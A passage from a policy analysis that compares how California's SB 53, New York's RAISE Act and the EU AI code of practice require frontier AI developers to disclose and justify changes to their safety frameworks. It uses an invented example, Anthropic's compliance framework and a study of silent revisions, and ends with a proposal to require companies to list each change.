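| What a regulator gets | Nothing | The full framework, with a changelog, version number and date | Nothing, unless the state makes a rule requiring the framework |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after approval, for the AI Office | 30 days |
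| Duty to list every change | No | No | No |
| Duty to keep old versions public | No | No | No |
| Records the company must keep | Redacted passages, for five years | Model documentation, for at least ten years after release | Redacted passages, for five years |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

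The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Every large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. Gallagher makes a similar point by comparing the $1 million with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. A customer who relied on a promise could not sue under either state's law, because only the Attorney General can sue under California's and New York's doesn't give the public a right to sue.

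Federal law could also override both states' laws. SB 53 includes a clause under which it gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order in which President Trump sought to limit state AI regulation. Gallagher reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but an act of Congress that followed the White House's recommendation could end the duty in both states to publish and justify changes.

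### Why a justification is not enough

A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but readers also need a list of the changes, and the old text to check that the list is complete.

SB 53's only rule on keeping records applies to redactions. A company that blacks out a paragraph to protect a trade secret must keep the hidden text for five years, but SB 53 doesn't require it to keep a copy of a paragraph it published and later deleted. US brokers, by contrast, must be able to recreate the original of a record they have altered.

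The EU code's ten-year rule covers descriptions of a model's design, tests and safeguards, but doesn't mention old frameworks. The AI Office receives every version of a framework, though, so it can build up a full set.

### One edit under each law

Suppose all these rules apply to the company with the invented policy on outside testing. On 20 May, its executives approve the change from "will" to "may". On 10 June, it releases a model that no outside laboratory has tested.

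In California, the company would first have to decide whether the edit is a material modification. SB 53 does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025), so the company could argue that a one-word edit doesn't materially modify a 40-page framework. Under Zhu's definition, which applies to each commitment separately, the change is clearly material.

If the company accepts this, it has until 19 June, nine days after the release, to publish the new text. It could justify the change by writing, "Few laboratories can do this work, so we have made our approach to outside testing more flexible." Readers would learn what the change was about and why it was made, but they would need an old copy to learn that the test used to be compulsory.

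SB 53 also has no rule for which version binds the company before it publishes the new one. The law penalises a company for failing to follow "its own" framework. The Attorney General could argue that the company broke the promise that was still on its website on 10 June. The company could reply that it had changed its framework three weeks earlier and was following the new version.

Another part of SB 53 would help more, because it requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report must include the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks. A reader should be able to learn on 10 June that no outside laboratory had tested the model for these risks. But the company doesn't have to mention in the report that it had promised such a test in March.

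In the EU, the AI Office would receive the new framework about two weeks before the release. Even if the changelog contained only the company's vague line about flexibility, the office could compare the two versions and find the "may". The public, including the journalist who reported the original promise, might learn nothing, because signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk.

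The result in New York would initially be the same as in California. However, the New York State Senate's bill creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication requirements, including a duty to send the office the frameworks. The office could probably use this power to require a public list of changes without a new law.

### Model cards and forecasts

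Under SB 53, a system card can serve as the transparency report for a new model. A "substantially modified" model needs a report too, but each company describes in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. Google's February 2026 update to Gemini 3 Deep Think came after the law took effect, so whether it needed a new report depended partly on criteria Google had written.

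SB 53 does not require a company to announce later edits to a card. The EU code is stricter. Its signatories send the regulator, the AI Office, a report on each model's risks, and an updated report needs a changelog, a version number and a date. But the company may publish only a summary of the report.

These duties don't cover public forecasts. Forecasting groups don't develop frontier models, and an executive who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2027 in a blog post can change the year without breaking any of the rules in the table. The one small exception is in the EU code, whose signatories must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, which someone could score as a forecast. A company that revised its estimate would have to record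 the change in its changelog, although the AI Office might be the only outside reader.

### Misleading statements and consumer law

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The ban could apply if the company in the example announced that its new version contained "only minor clarifications". It is harder to apply to a company that publishes the new text without describing the change, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write a shorter changelog.

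Consumer-protection law is broader because it also covers omissions. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a claim or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices.

In 2004, the FTC used this law against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. It accused the company of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. Gateway had then changed its privacy policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The company settled. In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of customers' data could be unfair or deceptive.

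A similar case about a safety framework is possible but would be harder to win. Suppose a customer buys a year's subscription in March because the company promises outside testing, and the company drops that promise in May. The FTC would have a reasonable argument if the company kept advertising the tests or hid the change from people who had already paid. But Gateway's customers had already handed over their data under the old promise, whereas the AI company could say its new rule affects only future models. Few consumers read a safety framework before subscribing, so the FTC might also struggle to show that the promise affected their choice. Even a successful case would come long after the company changed its framework.

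### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply. Anthropic said the new document would cover compliance with SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go beyond the law or differ from it. Anthropic repeated this distinction in July 2026.

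In the December announcement, Anthropic also praised SB 53 for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition grows. But having two documents limits that protection. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The commitment was in the voluntary policy, so Anthropic probably had no duty under SB 53 to publish or justify the change. Anthropic published and justified it at length anyway, but another company might not.

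Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the framework covers its approach to safeguards, its protection of model weights and its response to incidents. Both descriptions can be right, because a company can describe its approach to a safeguard without promising to use it in a particular case.

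Anthropic went further than SB 53 in one respect. It promised in the framework to publish a changelog as well as a justification within 30 days of a material update. Zhu reproduces the changelog from the July 2026 version:

| Version | Date | Main changes recorded | On the portal when Zhu looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 December 2025 | First version | No |
| 1.1 | 2 March 2026 | Revised tiers in all four risk categories and new tiers for harmful manipulation | No |
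| 1.2 | 8 June 2026 | Revised thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons | No |
| 2 | 24 July 2026 | Another revision of the threshold for automated AI research | Yes |

The entries include reasons, such as a better match with "our evolving threat models", so they may well satisfy the duty to justify changes. But they don't show whether a revised threshold became easier or harder for a model to reach. Zhu did not code these revisions, but most would probably count as only partially announced under the study's rules.

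Readers can't fill the gap by comparing versions, because the first three are missing. The portal may simply replace each file with the next, and Anthropic's announcement of the framework didn't promise to keep old versions available. Anthropic provides a more complete public history for its voluntary policy than for the document it wrote for the law. It links to every version of the policy since 2023 and promises to log all further changes.

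This would matter in a dispute about whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework in February 2026, when version 1 was in force. California's Attorney General could demand a copy of that version during an investigation, but a journalist would have to find someone who had saved one. Zhu describes the portal as gated, so web archives probably have difficulty copying it.

### Rates of silence before and after SB 53

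Zhu compared revisions made before and after 1 January 2026 and found no sign that companies had become more open. On the strict reading, which counts vague announcements as silent, 60% of material changes were silent before that date (92 of 153) and 67% after it (160 of 239). On the lenient reading, the rate rose from 23% to 35%.

Most of the overall increase comes from the change in which companies are in the sample, so these figures don't show that the law made companies more secretive. The earlier group has only three revisions, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The later group has five, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Naver. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. For those two companies together, the rate was 61% before and 63% after.

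The comparison also includes frameworks that SB 53 may not cover. Anthropic revised its voluntary policy, and it isn't clear that Naver is a large frontier developer under the law. Even when the law applies, it requires only a justification for a change, so the rate could stay the same if every company obeyed.

### A duty to list each change

Zhu proposes adding a duty that the law lacks, which would require a company to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. In the invented example, the entry could read: "Outside testing was required before each release and is now optional. This weakens the commitment." A researcher or legislator could understand this without having seen the old policy.

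The proposal's weak point is that Zhu would accept a redline as meeting the duty. A redline marks a deleted safety test the same way it marks a corrected comma, so a company could hide a weaker promise by reorganising the whole document at the same time. A reorganisation could also obscure a weaker promise unintentionally. Anthropic called version 3.0 of its policy "a comprehensive rewrite", and a redline of it would probably have been very hard to read. Zhu acknowledges that companies might comply in form only and warns regulators to guard against this.

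A better rule would require both a list of changes and a redline. Readers could use the list to find the important changes and the redline to check for anything missing from the list. The old version would have to stay online so that readers could check the redline itself. The list would also need a label for mixed changes, such as Meta's move from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The law would also need to define "material", or companies could leave out whatever they considered minor. Zhu's six features of a commitment, such as who must act and how strong the obligation is, would be a good starting point. Companies would still argue about borderline cases, but a regulator could ask which of the six features a disputed edit changed.

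The AI Office could make some progress without a new law. Zhu points out that it already receives what it needs to calculate a silent revision rate for every company that has signed the code. It would need enough staff to read the updates. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so comparing framework versions would take little of the unit's time.

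### Costs and side effects

Writing the list would take little time. The eight revisions behind Zhu's main results contain 392 material changes, an average of 49 each. If each entry took 15 minutes to write and check, an average list would take about 12 hours, and the list of 86 changes in Anthropic's version 3.0 would take less than 22. Legal review would add to the work, but companies with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford it.

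A more serious worry is that companies would promise less, as they might in response to public criticism. SB 53 already gives them a reason to, because it fines companies that break their own frameworks, and having to list every commitment they weaken or drop would make precise promises riskier still. But this duty might also discourage a company from replacing a detailed framework with a sparse one, since it would have to list everything it had dropped. The duty would not help with a framework that was sparse from the start, or with promises in a separate voluntary document. Lawmakers could extend it to voluntary policies, but some companies might then stop publishing them.

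Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing what companies must promise, since the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to set the best standards. A duty to list changes is compatible with that view, because the company would still write its own framework and could change it whenever it learned something new.

Companies might also list so many changes that readers miss the important ones. A law could reduce this problem by requiring companies to list weakened and removed commitments first and leave purely editorial changes to the redline. Entries about security could reveal weaknesses to attackers. SB 53 already lets companies redact sensitive passages if they describe and justify the redactions, and the same rule could apply to the list.

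The benefit would depend heavily on when the list was due. With a 30-day deadline, the invented company could publish a complete, honest list nine days after it released the untested model. If the company had to publish the list before releasing a model under the weaker rule, the researcher who joined because of the promise would have time to object.
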